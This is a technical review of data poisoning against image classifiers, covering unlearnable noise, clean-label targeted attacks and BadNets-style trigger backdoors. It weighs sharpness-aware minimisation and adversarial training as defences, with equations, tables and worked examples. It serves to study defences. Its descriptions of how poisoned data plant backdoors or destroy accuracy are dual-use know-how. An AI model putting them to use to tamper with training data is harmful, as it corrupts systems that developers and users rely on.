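# Sharpness-aware minimisation and adversarial training as defences against data poisoning: protection gained and clean accuracy lost

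## Poisoned training data and the two defences

Data poisoning is tampering with a machine-learning model's training data so that the finished model fails or misbehaves. An image classifier learns from a large set of labelled pictures, which developers often collect by scraping the web, where anyone can post a picture. Somebody who controls part of the set can therefore influence the model without having access to it. Some defences filter out suspicious images before training, others repair the model afterwards, and a third kind changes the training procedure to try to get a sound model from bad data. Adversarial training (AT) and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) are two procedures of this third kind that researchers have tried. AT trains the model on images altered to raise its error. SAM alters the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and trains for low error even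 after the alteration. Researchers originally designed AT to defend against attacks on finished models and SAM to improve accuracy on ordinary data, not to counter poisoning.

### Three kinds of poisoning

An availability attack lowers a model's accuracy on everything. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) added faint noise to every training image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They changed no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 and left the labels alone. A ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, reached 94.77% accuracy on unaltered test photographs after training on the original images, but 19.93% after training on the altered ones, where guessing would give 10%. Huang and colleagues chose the noise for each image to bring the model's error close to zero, so that training has almost nothing left to correct and the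 network learns little about what the photographs show.

People can also add such noise to protect their own data. Huang and colleagues wanted people to be able to post photographs that nobody could use to train a face-recognition system, and *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews later research with that aim. For people protecting their data, a training method that recovers the lost accuracy is an attack, but the technical question is still whether the method can recover it.

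Targeted poisoning has a narrower aim, which is to make the model misclassify one chosen test image that nobody has modified. If the attacker wants a photograph of an aeroplane to be classified as a frog, the method in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) is to alter a picture of a frog slightly, until the network's internal description of it nearly matches that of the aeroplane. The altered picture still looks like a frog and is labelled "frog", and a model that learns this label tends to give it to the aeroplane too. One such picture was enough when the victim only adapted an existing network to a new task, but the attack needed about 50 when the victim trained the whole network. Later, *MetaPoison* (2020) reported the first success of this type against networks that start from random weights, and *Witches' Brew*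 (Geiping, 2020) extended it to ImageNet, a far larger collection, while altering only a small fraction of the images.

In a backdoor attack, the model learns to output the attacker's chosen class whenever an image contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a detector of American traffic signs on data that included stop signs with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, labelled as speed-limit signs. The detector classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. On signs without it, average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector trained on clean data. The detector also classified a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow note stuck on it as a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence.

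Gu and colleagues changed labels, so a person checking the training set would see a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. The attacks on CIFAR-10 and on the aeroplane are clean-label attacks, which alter images slightly but keep the correct labels, so a person making the same check would find nothing wrong. Zhu (2019) stresses in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* that the attacker needs no control over whoever does the labelling. Backdoors can also be clean-label, and *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019) describes one. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) tested a variant in which the attacker makes only small changes to the training images and uses the visible patch only at test time.

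### What the experiments measure

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unmodified test data, whatever data the model trained on. It is the natural measure of an availability attack, and the 19.93% above is a clean accuracy. It indicates almost nothing about the success of the other attacks, since a good backdoor barely changes it. Backdoors are measured by the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's class, which was 90.3% for the yellow square. A single targeted attack either works or fails, so experimenters repeat it with many target images and report the share of successes. Average clean accuracy can also hide damage to one class. In the yellow-square detector, the average fell by 0.7 percentage points, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%.

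Two further quantities describe how much the attacker can change. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker has altered. It was 100% in the CIFAR-10 experiment and as little as 10% in a handwritten-digit backdoor that Gu and colleagues also built. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed to one input, measured by a rule called a norm. The ℓ∞ norm counts only the biggest change to any single pixel value, so "ε = 8/255" lets every pixel value change by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. The ℓ2 norm measures straight-line distance over all the pixels. A defender who uses AT also picks a budget, which need not match the attacker's.

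Robust accuracy, unlike these other measures, is accuracy on test images that an attacker has perturbed after training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, reported that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 87.3% accurate on natural test images and 45.8% accurate under their strongest attack. Their training images were not poisoned, so neither figure shows how the network would have performed if they had been. Conversely, a model trained on poisoned data could have high clean accuracy and still fail on nearly every image perturbed at test time.

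Researchers use "robust" for three different properties, which makes it easy to miss that evidence for one is not evidence for another. Mądry and colleagues use it for resistance to test-time perturbations. Geiping and colleagues put it in their title and mean resistance to poisoned training data. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), who introduced SAM in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, claim robustness to label noise, meaning wrong labels that need not come from an adversary.

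### Adversarial training

Ordinary training uses a loss, a number that grows as the model's answers get worse. For each batch of images the computer works out the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in weight space along which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a small step the other way. The learning rate sets the size of the step. AT puts an attack inside this loop. Writing θ for the weights, x for an image, y for its label and δ for a change to the image, Mądry and colleagues state the aim as

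min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where L is the loss and E the average over the data. In words: find weights for which even the worst permitted change to a typical image does little harm.

Nobody can compute that inner maximum exactly for a neural network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss here. It runs as follows for each image:

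1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. With the weights held fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed amount α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Project: pull back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then train on the result with the original label.

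The CIFAR-10 experiments used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8. A pixel with an original value of 100 might start, at random, at 103. If the gradient keeps the same sign, the pixel moves to 105, 107 and then 109, which the projection cuts to 108, where it stays for the remaining steps.

Each PGD step takes one gradient computation and the weight update takes another, so seven steps require eight gradient computations per batch, where ordinary training needs one. Some versions need less computation, but Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained against a single large step learned to resist that step and nothing stronger. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images, the final losses clustered tightly, and they found no rare perturbation that was much worse. This is some empirical evidence that PGD works well among first-order attacks, which use only gradients,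 but it does not prove that PGD finds the true maximum. AT also lowers accuracy on clean data, and this reduction needs to be measured separately.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

SAM has the same min-max shape, with the perturbation moved from the image to the weights. Foret and colleagues start from an old observation: a large network can fit its training data with many different weight settings, and these differ in how well they do on new data. Settings in flat regions, where the loss hardly changes when the weights move a little, often seem to do better than settings at the bottom of a narrow valley. So they minimise the worst loss in a neighbourhood. With w for the weights and v for a change to them,

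min over w of [ max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + v) ]

plus the usual penalty on large weights. The number ρ is the SAM radius. Subtracting L(w) from the inner maximum leaves a measure of sharpness, the most that the loss can rise within distance ρ.

In practice each update has two steps. The algorithm computes the gradient g at the current weights and climbs a distance ρ along it, to w + ρg/‖g‖; dividing by the length ‖g‖ makes the climb the same size however steep the slope. It then computes a second gradient at that higher point, returns to the original weights, and applies the second gradient there:

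w ← w − η ∇L(w + ρg/‖g‖)

where η is the learning rate and ∇L the gradient of the loss. That makes two gradient computations per update, twice the ordinary cost and a quarter of the cost of seven-step AT. Foret and colleagues allowed for this by giving ordinary training up to twice as many passes through the data in their comparisons. They recommend ρ = 0.05 as a default.

The SAM update makes two approximations. It replaces the true worst point with the point reached by a single step up the gradient, and it drops a term involving second derivatives. When Foret and colleagues restored that term in an initial experiment, results got worse, and they could not explain why. *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines the first approximation. For a small step, the loss rises by about ρ‖g‖, the step length times the gradient norm, plus a term that depends on curvature.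 Away from a minimum the gradient is large and ρ‖g‖ dominates, so on their account SAM mostly penalises steep slopes for much of training and responds to curvature only late in training. This matters for defence because people tend to explain SAM's effects there by flatness, as though the algorithm measured it directly.

### One weight in two valleys

A model with a single weight, w, illustrates the two steps. Its loss is ½hw², a parabola with its minimum at w = 0 and gradient hw. The curvature is h, so the valley is sharp when h = 10 and flat when h = 1. The learning rate and ρ are both 0.1, and w starts at 0.01, close to the minimum.

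In the sharp valley, SAM first climbs from 0.01 to 0.11, where the gradient is 1.1. It then subtracts 0.1 times that gradient, or 0.11, from the original 0.01. The weight lands at −0.10, ten times as far from the bottom as it started. In the flat valley, SAM climbs to the same point, but the gradient there is only 0.11, so it subtracts 0.011 and the weight lands at −0.001.

| Update | Gradient descent, h = 10 | SAM, h = 10 | Gradient descent, h = 1 | SAM, h = 1 |
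|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.009 | −0.001 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.0081 | 0.0091 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.0073 | −0.0018 |
| Long run | 0 | ±0.10 | 0 | about ±0.005 |

Plain gradient descent settles at the bottom of either valley. SAM ends up bouncing in both, but its swings are about twenty times as wide in the sharp valley, and the loss at the turning points there is about 3,600 times as high. If the sharp valley were only a narrow slot in a larger landscape, with walls less than 0.10 from its centre, a weight swinging by 0.10 could not stay in it.

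*The Dynamics of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Bartlett, Long and Bousquet, 2022) gives the width of the bounce as ηρh/(2 − ηh). Its theorem covers any number of weights but assumes that ηh is below one half. The sharp valley here has ηh = 1, which breaks that assumption, but with one weight the arithmetic in the table agrees with the formula. The paper also shows that when the curvature varies from place to place, as it does in a real network, the bouncing causes a slow drift towards wider minima.

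Bartlett and colleagues point out, however, that the bounce is not a solution of the min-max problem. The worst-case loss is smallest at w = 0 in both valleys. The sharp valley is still worse under this objective, because the loss within distance ρ of its bottom can rise to 0.05, against 0.005 in the flat one. The bouncing comes from the algorithm and depends on its settings. Si and Yun (2023), in *Practical Sharpness-Aware Minimization Cannot Converge All the Way to Optima*, prove that on such bowl-shaped losses SAM approaches the bottom if the learning rate is small enough for the length of the run, even with ρ held constant. When each gradient comes from a random sample of the data, as it does in practice, an error of order ρ² can remain permanently.

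Evidence from real networks is consistent with this. Deng and Pang (2026), in *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, derive an upper limit on the curvature of any minimum at which SAM is stable, under fairly strong assumptions about behaviour near the minimum. Doubling the radius ρ lowers this limit by about a fifth. In the 900 networks they trained on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, larger radii were associated with lower curvature, but too large a radius could reduce test accuracy, which limits how far a defender can raise ρ.

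### Why either method might stop a poison

Many poisons make small changes to the input, which is what adversarial training (AT) trains against. The match is closest for the availability attack. Huang and colleagues make their noise by running PGD in reverse, lowering the loss where AT raises it, so a defender using AT with a similar perturbation limit might raise the loss on each image enough for the model to learn from it again. The match is looser for targeted poisoning, where the attacker wants the trained weights to lower the loss on a different image, the aeroplane, while AT raises the loss on the current training image. Geiping and colleagues note that ordinary AT still gives some protection but reduces accuracy. A yellow square on a stop sign falls outside the usual perturbation limit because it changes a few pixels by far more than 8.

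SAM might defend against backdoors by steering training away from the weights that encode them. A backdoored model has to encode an extra rule that it would never have learned from clean data, and Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in their traffic-sign detector that became active only when the trigger was present. If such unusual weights lie in sharp regions of the loss landscape, as some researchers claim, SAM should move away from them. But SAM computes sharpness from the training data it receives. If those data are poisoned and the poisoned solution is flat, SAM can converge there as readily as anywhere else.

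## What the two methods cost when the data are clean

Both methods have drawbacks even when nobody has poisoned the data. In *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) measured these by training the same networks on clean data with ordinary training, SAM and AT, then recording their clean and robust accuracy.

Their main network was a PreActResNet-18, a close relative of the ResNet-18 in the availability attack, and they trained it for 100 passes through CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. For ordinary training they used either stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the batch-by-batch procedure described earlier, or Adam, a variant that adapts the step size to each weight. The SAM radii ranged from 0.1 to 0.4, two to eight times the default that Foret and colleagues recommend. They ran two versions of AT, one with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and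 one with an ℓ2 budget of 128/255.

The table gives percentages averaged over three runs. The ℓ∞ columns show accuracy under ten-step PGD with a budget of 1/255. The ℓ2 columns show accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, with a budget of 32/255.

| Training | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 ℓ∞ | CIFAR-100 ℓ2 | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10 ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
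| Adam | 76.0 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 93.9 | 17.4 | 13.9 |
| SGD | 76.5 | 13.3 | 11.4 | 94.5 | 37.9 | 31.7 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 77.7 | 20.3 | 19.6 | 95.4 | 46.2 | 43.6 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.2 | 78.8 | 22.9 | 20.2 | 95.5 | 51.3 | 48.1 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.3 | 78.7 | 25.5 | 22.6 | 95.4 | 51.2 | 47.8 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 78.7 | 29.5 | 25.4 | 94.7 | 56.4 | 51.8 |
| AT, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 58.3 | 55.0 | 52.4 | 84.5 | 81.8 | 79.5 |
| AT, ℓ2 128/255 | 64.2 | 56.6 | 57.5 | 89.2 | 84.1 | 84.8 |

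In the paper's main comparison, on CIFAR-100, replacing Adam with SAM raises robust accuracy in the ℓ2 test from 3.4% to 25.4% and clean accuracy from 76.0% to 78.7%. AT reaches 52.4% or 57.5% robust accuracy in the same test but loses 12 to 18 points of clean accuracy. Adam is a weak baseline, though, and switching from Adam to SGD raises robust accuracy to 11.4%, so SAM accounts for 14 of the 22 points gained.

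The sizes of these gains are also less certain than three averaged runs might suggest. The paper gives robust accuracy at ρ = 0.3 on CIFAR-10 as 47.8% in one place and 57.8% in another. It also reports 41.5% for SGD under ℓ2 PGD on CIFAR-10, while an earlier workshop paper from an overlapping team, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Wei, Zhu and Zhang, 2023), reports 51.7% for the same type of network and attack, although SAM outperforms SGD in both papers.

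### A very small test budget

The ℓ2 budget of 32/255 is about 0.125, a quarter of the 0.5 that researchers normally use on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, and an attacker who spread this budget evenly over them could change each by only about 0.6 on the 0–255 scale. The ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 is an eighth of the usual 8/255.

In the headline table, AT trained against perturbations four or eight times as large as those in the test, so it gave up some clean accuracy for protection that the test did not measure. When Zhang and colleagues trained with an ℓ2 budget of only 16/255 on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy was 74.3%, about two points below SGD, and robust accuracy was 57.9%, more than twice SAM's. On CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues measured 94.5% clean accuracy at the same budget, compared with 94.6% for ordinary training.

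The second concerns SAM, whose protection shrinks quickly as the attack grows. Wei and colleagues also tested an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255:

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 at 2/255 | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 94.6 | 8.9 | 76.9 | 1.7 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7 | 15.6 | 78.7 | 6.5 |
| AT, ℓ∞ 1/255 | 93.7 | 75.5 | 73.1 | 46.6 |
| AT, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 92.8 | 79.6 | 70.1 | 50.6 |
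| AT, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 90.9 | 81.3 | 66.2 | 52.0 |
| AT, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 84.2 | 78.4 | 60.4 | 50.4 |

On CIFAR-10, AT with the smallest perturbation budget lowers clean accuracy by 0.9 points and raises accuracy under attack by 67 points. SAM raises accuracy under attack by 7 points without lowering clean accuracy. Most of AT's loss in clean accuracy comes from training with larger budgets, and increasing the budget from 4/255 to 8/255 lowered both clean accuracy and accuracy under this attack.

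More recent tests go up to the usual budget. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained a larger network, a ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 with SAM at ρ = 0.3. Their attack used 100 PGD steps and had to produce a particular wrong class, which is harder than producing any wrong class, so their figures at 1/255 are higher than those above. At that budget, SAM kept 79.1% accuracy against 66.5% for ordinary training. At 3/255 the figures were 7.5% and 3.7%, and at 5/255 both networks scored 0.7%. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, SAM kept its advantage at larger budgets, scoring 29.4% against 17.5% at 5/255 and 8.3% against 4.0% at 8/255, where AT scored 63.2%.

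SAM also gave a small gain in robustness without a loss of clean accuracy outside the main experiment. On Tiny ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues found that it raised robust accuracy from 2.5% to 10.3%, while clean accuracy went from 57.4% to 57.9%. In a language model classifying film reviews as positive or negative, SAM cut the success rate of one word-substitution attack from 22.7% to 17.1%, with accuracy practically unchanged. However, the gain varies with the network. On CIFAR-10 with ρ = 0.1, it was 11.9 points for the PreActResNet-18 but only 2.4 for a wider network.

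### Why perturbing weights might discourage fragile features

Suppose one layer of a network multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. Changing the input by δ adds Wδ to the layer's output, and changing the weights by Δ adds Δx. Both changes disturb the input to later layers, so training a network to tolerate one may also help it tolerate the other.

Zhang and colleagues develop this intuition in a classification task simple enough to solve on paper. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature is sturdy: it equals y with probability p, and no small perturbation can flip it. The other n features are fragile: each is a normally distributed number with variance 1 and mean ηy, where η is small. A single fragile feature is nearly useless, but many of them together can predict the label very well. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and outputs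 the sign of the sum. If the fragile features all have weight 1, the only unknown is w, the weight on the sturdy one. Ordinary training gives

w = ln(p/(1 − p)) / 2η

Under AT with an ℓ∞ budget ε smaller than η, the attacker shifts every fragile feature by ε towards the wrong class. This reduces its useful mean from η to η − ε, and the best weight becomes

w = ln(p/(1 − p)) / 2(η − ε)

which is larger, so the classifier depends more on the sturdy feature.

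For example, with p = 0.9, 400 fragile features, η = 0.1 and ε = 0.08, ordinary training sets w to about 11, and the classifier is right 98.8% of the time on clean inputs and 79.0% under attack. AT sets w to about 55, which raises accuracy under attack to 90.0% but lowers clean accuracy to 92.3%, not far above the 90% that the sturdy feature would give alone. Clean accuracy falls because AT mostly stops using the fragile features, which contain real information about the label.

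This is the usual explanation of why AT loses clean accuracy, and good experimental evidence shows that image classifiers use such features. Crawford and colleagues repeated a 2019 experiment in which every training image is perturbed until a network assigns it to a randomly chosen class, and is then labelled with that class. To a person, the data look mislabelled, because a cat labelled "ship" still looks like a cat. Yet a new network trained on them classified 62.0% of unmodified CIFAR-10 test images correctly. It can only have learned this from patterns that faint noise can add or remove. Zhang and colleagues give a second, compatible reason, which is that AT trains on perturbed images while clean accuracy is measured on natural ones.

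In the same simplified task, SAM also raises w, the weight on the sturdy feature. Accuracy falls slightly faster when w is too low than when it is too high, so the safest centre for a range of weights is slightly above the best single weight. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, for a small radius ρ, SAM multiplies w by about 1 + ⅔ρ², while AT multiplies it by η/(η − ε). With η = 0.1, a SAM radius of 0.1 would raise the weight by 0.7%, while an AT budget of 0.01 would raise it by 11%. By this calculation, SAM has the same kind of effect as AT but needs a much larger perturbation to match its size.

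The calculation contains a mistake, however, and correcting it makes the effect in this task even weaker. The proof uses the factor e^(−w²), but the normal distribution gives e^(−w²/2n). With the correct factor, SAM's multiplier is about 1 + ρ²/3n. For 400 features and a radius of 0.1, this is an increase of less than one part in 100,000. SAM still moves the weight in the right direction, but by far too little to explain a doubling of robust accuracy in a real network. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the analysis does not directly apply to networks with many layers.

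Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, link flatness to robustness more generally. They show that for any small change to an input, some change to the weights produces the same output, and they bound the size of that weight change by the ratio of the output's sensitivity to inputs to its sensitivity to weights. If the loss stays low throughout a large enough neighbourhood of the weights, it should therefore also stay low for slightly perturbed inputs. When the ratio is large, that neighbourhood may have to be much wider than any radius at which SAM still trains well. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, conclude that flatness implies local but not global robustness, which fits how quickly SAM's protection disappears between 1/255 and 5/255.

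### Does SAM learn sturdier features?

Crawford and colleagues tested the claim about features directly, and their results count against it. They distinguish two ways a perturbation can fool a network. It can add or remove a fragile pattern that really predicts the class. Other networks trained on the same data should then react to it too. Or it can exploit an accidental weakness in one network's trained weights, which they call an adversarial bug.

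To tell these apart, they trained four more copies of each network from different random starting weights. They then compared the copies' average output on the original image with their average output on the perturbed one. A score near 0 means that the perturbation barely changed the average output, so it exploited a bug. A score of 1 means that the average output changed as much as it normally does between clean images from the two classes.

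At a budget of 1/255, 64.3% of the successful attacks on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored below 0.1, compared with 27.8% for the SAM network. Fewer attacks on the SAM network succeeded in total, so SAM had removed many of the bugs. This makes sense if bugs come from sharpness, and the researchers did find sharper minima around the bugs when they plotted the loss around sample images.

The next test measured how large a perturbation had to be to change the predictive features, using the copies to judge when they had changed. The average ℓ2 size was 0.38 for ordinary training, 0.38 for SAM and 1.61 for AT. On SVHN the figures were 0.65, 0.59 and 1.03. By this measure, AT clearly made the features more robust, but SAM did not.

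Four copies are a small sample, and the researchers say that bugs and feature-based attacks probably lie on a continuum rather than in two separate groups. But their account, unlike the simplified task, explains why SAM keeps its clean accuracy. A network that still uses the fragile features loses nothing that helps it on clean images. The account also suggests that SAM has a weakness against poisoning. The noise that Huang and colleagues added to CIFAR-10 is a faint pattern that any network trained on those data can learn. If SAM leaves a network's reliance on such patterns unchanged, there is little reason to expect it to stop the network from learning this one.

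### What adversarial training costs now

The reported loss of clean accuracy from AT varies widely with the budget, the network and the dataset. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, Zhang and colleagues measured a loss of 10 points for the PreActResNet-18 and 8 for the wider network. On Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 57.4% to 32.3%. For full ImageNet, Fowl and colleagues, in their 2021 work on availability attacks, quote a fall from 76.13% to 47.91% for a ResNet-50 at the same budget. This 28-point loss is about three times the loss on CIFAR-10, so a defence that seems acceptable on CIFAR-10 may lose too much accuracy on a larger and more varied dataset.

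Adding weight perturbations to adversarial training does not reliably reduce the loss of clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tested adversarial weight perturbation, which perturbs images and weights together, on CIFAR-10. It raised clean accuracy from 89.2% to 89.7% in the ℓ2 version but lowered it from 84.5% to 82.0% in the ℓ∞ version. Robust accuracy rose slightly in both.

AT may also lower accuracy on images that are degraded but not attacked. Zhang and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 images with defects such as fog, blur and noise, AT at 8/255 averaged 15.7% accuracy, against 34.9% for SGD and 32.6% for SAM. This result needs replication, because the AT network scored 84.5% on the original images but only 16.1% on those with altered brightness, and the two scores are hard to reconcile.

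More recently, Crawford and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with the standard recipe that Mądry and colleagues used in 2017, seven PGD steps and a budget of 8/255. Clean accuracy fell from 94.1% with ordinary training to 87.8%, which is within a point of the 2017 network's. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 61.6%. This is higher than in 2017, but the two figures come from different attacks, so the difference does not measure progress. Crawford and colleagues needed an adversarially trained network for comparison and were not trying to minimise the loss of clean accuracy, so a team that did try might well lose less than 6 points.

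## Adversarial training when every training image has been perturbed

Adversarial training (AT) reduces clean accuracy, but it may recover much more than that if an attacker has poisoned the data. The case for AT is strongest against the availability attack, where filtering cannot help because the attacker has altered every training image and removing them all would leave nothing to train on. In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) proposed standard AT as the defence, proved a theorem about why it should work and tested it against six attacks.

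### Why AT covers the original images

Suppose an attacker changes an original image x by at most ε to produce the poisoned image x̂. AT on x̂ with a budget of ε looks for the highest loss within ε of x̂. That region includes x, so the highest loss there is at least the loss on x.

For example, if the attacker raised a pixel value from 100 to 108, AT with a budget of 8 allows every value from 100 to 116, which includes the original 100. The same holds for every pixel of every image, and therefore for the average over the data:

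average of L(θ, x, y) ≤ average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x̂ + δ, y) ]

The left side is the loss on clean data, which the developer wants to reduce but cannot compute. The right side is the loss that adversarial training minimises on the poisoned data.

Tao and colleagues state this for whole distributions of images. They measure the distance between two distributions with the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which is the largest distance within any pair when the images of one are matched as closely as possible with those of the other. Pairs with different labels count as infinitely far apart, so the theorem covers only clean-label attacks. The proof still uses the symmetry of distance. It requires the defender to use the attacker's norm and a budget at least as large as the attacker's, but it holds for any type of network and however the attacker chose the noise.

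The theorem's upper limit on the loss for natural images can be far above the actual loss. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained got 12.7% of natural test images wrong and 54.2% of perturbed ones. If the loss is the error rate, the theorem's upper limit on the error for natural images would have been at least 54.2%.

The theorem also does not show that training can make the right side small. An attacker may be able to choose noise that keeps the worst-case loss high for any weights the network is likely to reach, and later researchers designed attacks to defeat AT. PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so the training loss may understate the true worst case. Tao and colleagues also acknowledge that their defence relies on generalisation, meaning that low loss on the original training images must carry over to new images. They leave analysing this to future work.

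### A worked example with 10,000 fragile features

To show what AT does to a poisoned classifier, Tao and colleagues use a task much like the simplified one Zhang and colleagues later used for SAM. The main difference is that the sturdy feature, like the fragile ones, is normally distributed, with the label y (+1 or −1) as its mean. The d fragile features again have mean ηy, and all features have standard deviation σ. Here σ = 1, η = 0.01 and d = 10,000.

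The attacker may shift each feature by up to 0.02. This is too little to matter for the sturdy feature, but it is twice the mean of a fragile one. The attacker can therefore reverse the fragile features, moving their mean from 0.01y to −0.01y, or exaggerate them, moving it to 0.03y. Reversal causes the classifier to give these features weights of the wrong sign, while exaggeration causes it to give them too much weight.

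The classifier again outputs the sign of a weighted sum, with weight a on the sturdy feature and weight b on each fragile one. On clean data with label +1, the sum has mean a + 10,000 × 0.01b, or a + 100b, and variance a² + 10,000b². The classifier is right when the sum is positive, so

clean accuracy = Φ( (a + 100b) / √(a² + 10,000b²) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Ordinary training, with unlimited data, sets each weight in proportion to the mean of its feature in the training set.

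| Training | a | b | Mean of sum | Standard deviation | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clean data | 1 | 0.01 | 2 | 1.414 | 92.1% |
| Ordinary, reversed | 1 | −0.01 | 0 | 1.414 | 50.0% |
| Ordinary, exaggerated | 1 | 0.03 | 4 | 3.162 | 89.7% |
| AT, reversed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 84.1% |
| AT, exaggerated | 0.98 | 0.01 | 1.98 | 1.400 | 92.1% |

With a budget of 0.02, AT's inner attack shifts every feature by 0.02 in whichever direction increases the classifier's loss. After exaggeration, this brings the fragile mean from 0.03 back to 0.01, its value in the clean data, and the resulting classifier is almost identical to one trained on clean data. After reversal, a negative weight would reduce the loss without the inner attack, but the attack shifts the mean from −0.01 to +0.01, where that weight increases the loss. A positive weight increases the loss with or without the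 shift. The best weight is therefore zero, so the classifier ignores the reversed features and AT does not recover the information in them.

By the same formula, AT lowers accuracy on clean data from 92.1% to 84.1%, because the inner attack moves the fragile mean from 0.01 to −0.01 and AT again sets the weight to zero. This 8-point loss compares with a 34-point gain under reversal. AT does better on exaggerated data than on clean data because the attacker has made the fragile features strong enough to survive the inner attack.

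Reversal does more damage as the number of fragile features grows. With 40,000 of them, the poisoned classifier is right only 9.0% of the time, while adversarial training keeps accuracy at 84.1%. But exaggeration never lowers the ordinary classifier's accuracy by more than about 3.5 points in this example, however many fragile features there are. Real networks lose far more accuracy to the corresponding attack, so the example does not fully explain what happens in them.

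### Six attacks on CIFAR-10

For the main experiment, Tao and colleagues built five kinds of noise and added a sixth from earlier work:

- P1 pushes each image towards a wrong class, always the same one for a given true class. This corresponds to reversal.
- P2 pushes each image further towards its own class, which corresponds to exaggeration and resembles the noise of Huang and colleagues.
- P3 and P4 are versions of P1 and P2 that add one shared pattern to all images of a class.
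- P5 adds one random pattern per class and needs no network to compute it.
- L2C, which Feng, Cai and Zhou published in 2019, trains a separate network to generate the noise. It took 7,412 minutes on CIFAR-10, against 39 or fewer for the others.

They then trained a ResNet-18 on each poisoned set. The attacker and defender each had an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The table gives clean accuracy in percent. GAIRAT and FAT are variants of AT. GAIRAT weights some images more than others, and FAT uses milder perturbations.

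| Poison | Ordinary training | Random noise | AT with PGD | GAIRAT | FAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.62 | 94.26 | 85.18 | 81.90 | 87.43 |
| L2C | 15.76 | 17.10 | 82.84 | 79.96 | 85.51 |
| P1 | 15.70 | 17.32 | 84.18 | 79.61 | 86.05 |
| P2 | 61.35 | 63.36 | 86.74 | 82.68 | 88.98 |
| P3 | 9.40 | 10.52 | 86.37 | 82.05 | 84.39 |
| P4 | 13.58 | 14.37 | 83.18 | 82.81 | 84.22 |
| P5 | 10.12 | 27.56 | 84.57 | 82.28 | 87.78 |

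AT with PGD lowers accuracy by 9.4 points when the training data are clean. When they are poisoned, it raises accuracy by 25 points against P2 and by 67 to 77 points against the other attacks. The resulting accuracy is between 82.84% and 86.74%, close to the 85.18% reached with clean data. Nearly all of the remaining loss therefore comes from AT itself rather than from the poison.

Adding random noise to the images during training gains no more than about 2 points, except against P5, where it gains 17. Random noise of the permitted size rarely points in the direction that would cancel the attacker's pattern, whereas PGD searches for such directions. The P2 results also give some support to the Gaussian example, since all three forms of AT did 0.8 to 1.6 points better on P2 data than on clean data. However, these are single runs, and AT did not consistently do better on data from P4, which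 uses the same idea with a shared pattern.

For a developer who doesn't know whether the data are poisoned, these figures imply that AT gives higher expected accuracy than ordinary training if the chance of an attack on the whole dataset is above 11 or 12% for five of the attacks, or 27% for P2. But a developer with a few hundred trustworthy labelled images could use ordinary training first and test the model on those images. The test would reveal an accuracy of 10 or 15%, and the developer could switch to AT only then.

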